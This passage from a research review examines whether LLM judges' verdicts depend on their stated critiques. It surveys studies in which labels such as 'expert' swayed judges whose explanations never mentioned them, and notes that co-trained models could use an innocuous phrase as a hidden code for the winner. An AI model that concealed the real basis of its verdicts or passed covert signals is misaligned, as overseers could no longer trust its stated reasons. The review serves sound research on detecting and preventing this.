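Most of these tests grew out of work on models' step-by-step reasoning. In their review of that work, Zaman and Srivastava trace two of the main approaches to 2023. Turpin and colleagues planted hints in prompts and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned them. Lanham and colleagues corrupted the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed.

Studies of judges have mostly followed the first approach. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that labels such as "expert" or "LLM" and more recent dates shifted judges' verdicts, but the critiques often omitted them. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found similar effects in every model it covered. Open-weight judges occasionally acknowledged the labels. Closed models did so less often, though they were no less biased.

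In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of summaries. In most of their experiments, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so labels giving their sources shouldn't have affected the choice. The judges first saw false labels and then the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, they changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time.

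The explanations also changed when the verdict stayed the same. Their average distance from the explanations written without labels was 0.75 to 0.81, out of a maximum of 1. That is surprisingly high for two explanations of the same comparison, so the measure may exaggerate the change. Still, the result is consistent with a judge that chooses first and writes its explanation afterward.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that failing to mention a hint is weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. In its experiments, models failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed their answer. But for some models, other tests classified more than half of these explanations as faithful. When the researchers sampled 16 explanations, one model mentioned a hint attributed to a professor in at least one of them nearly 90% of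 the time. Taking more samples made little difference for hints in the form of metadata or visual markers.

They also found that part of a hint's effect could pass through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Similarly, an "expert" label might make a judge search harder for one response's strengths, and the strengths it lists might decide the verdict. The critique would then influence the verdict without mentioning the label.

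No published study appears to have replaced the critiques of a judge trained with critique rewards and measured whether its verdicts changed to match. We therefore don't know whether RationaleRM, R-Align or DECERT made verdicts more dependent on critiques. The test would take little compute, because R-Align and DECERT have released trained judges and each trial needs only a short verdict. The most useful comparison would be with a verdict-only judge built from the same model.

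### Training the judge to depend on its critique

If the tests show that the verdict depends little on the critique, a developer could reward that dependence directly. Yu and colleagues added their measures of causal importance and sufficiency to the reward for correct answers. Both properties improved, and accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary reward. In *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, Akter (2025) corrupts a reasoning step during training, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, and penalises the model if it still gives its original answer. This made answers up to 70 percentage points more sensitive to such changes than other training methods did.

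The effect may depend on the kind of corruption. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) proposes rewarding a model when removing a step changes its answer. In that setting, Akter's approach did no better than ordinary GRPO.

Simply rewarding a judge for changing its verdict when the critique changes could also reward gullibility. If a tester inserts a false critique and the judge checks the responses and keeps its correct verdict, such a reward would penalise good behaviour. It seems better to reward the judge for changing its verdict only when the tester has edited the response and the critique together, so that the new critique is true. The reward should also favour keeping the same verdict when only the wording changes.

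### Deciding from the critique alone

A developer can guarantee that the verdict depends on the critique by closing the direct route. One model reads the responses and writes the critique, and a second model, the reader, sees only the critique and gives the verdict. If the first model writes critique $r$ with probability $\pi(r)$, and the reader then chooses the correct verdict $v^*$ with probability $q(v^* \mid r)$, the expected verdict reward is

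$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_r \pi(r) \, q(v^* \mid r).$$

Even a verdict-only reward now depends on what the critique contains. An empty critique leaves the reader guessing and earns about 0.5 on average, while one that clearly establishes the deciding fault might earn 0.95. False claims can earn the reward if they point to the right response, so the developer would still need to check whether the critique's claims are true.

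The critique also mustn't name the winner, because the first model could then choose by any method and pass on the answer. Training both models together makes this harder to prevent, because they might learn to use an ordinary phrase, such as "a friendly tone", as a code for the winner. Using a fixed reader that the developer replaces from time to time would reduce this risk.

A program can also replace the reader. The clinical trial paper proposes a system that derives both the decision and the conditions that determine it from formalised inputs. If the formalisation is correct, the stated reasons necessarily determine the decision. DECERT's template would allow something similar, since a program could add up the weights of the criteria each response wins.

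The closest existing method for judges is Proof-Before-Preference, which Tapwal and colleagues tested alongside the ordinary prompt. It works in three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, and can't change them afterwards.
2. It scores each summary using only these notes.
3. It adds up the scores to reach a verdict.

With this method, the judges changed their verdicts after seeing the true labels only 5% to 22% of the time. They also recognised 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs as ties, compared with almost none under the ordinary prompt. However, the published prompt includes the summaries and their labels alongside the instruction to use only the notes. The judge can therefore apparently still base its verdict directly on them, and the method relies on the judge following instructions. The study covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals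 or results from repeated runs.

Letting the reader see only the critique can lower accuracy, because it can't check the responses when the critique is wrong or leaves something out. Suppose critiques contain the deciding reason for 70 of 100 pairs, and the reader gets 90% of those right. It has to guess on the other 30, so its expected accuracy is 78%. If an ordinary judge did equally well on the first 70 but got 65% of the rest right by looking at the responses, its accuracy would be 82.5%.

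Some preferences may also be hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that predict human choices from written criteria with models that also read the full text. The 42 tasks included predicting which papers a conference would accept and which stories readers would vote for. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks varied more widely, with gaps of 8% to 26% within mathematics.

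These figures are only a rough guide to what a judge would lose. Spangher and colleagues scored texts against general criteria, whereas a critique can quote the exact sentence that makes one story better than another. They also don't claim that everything their criteria missed can't be put into words. But they found that a preference model lost more of what the criteria missed when it put more emphasis on the stated criteria, which is a reason to be careful about using this design for creative writing.

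Even if the verdict depends entirely on the critique, the critique itself may be a rationalisation. A model biased towards bulleted lists could favour A for its formatting, then report only B's faults and never mention the lists. The critique would at least have to contain claims that support the verdict, and a grader could check those claims for errors and important omissions.

A developer could collect two verdicts for each comparison, one from the full judge and one from a reader that sees only the critique. When the two agree, the policy can receive the usual reward. In code or mathematics, disagreement probably means that the critique has missed or misstated something, so the developer could leave that comparison out of training. In fiction, the full judge may be responding to a real quality that it can't describe, and dropping every disagreement would make the policy less likely to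 learn such qualities. For fiction, it would be better to have people review a sample of the disagreements before dropping any.
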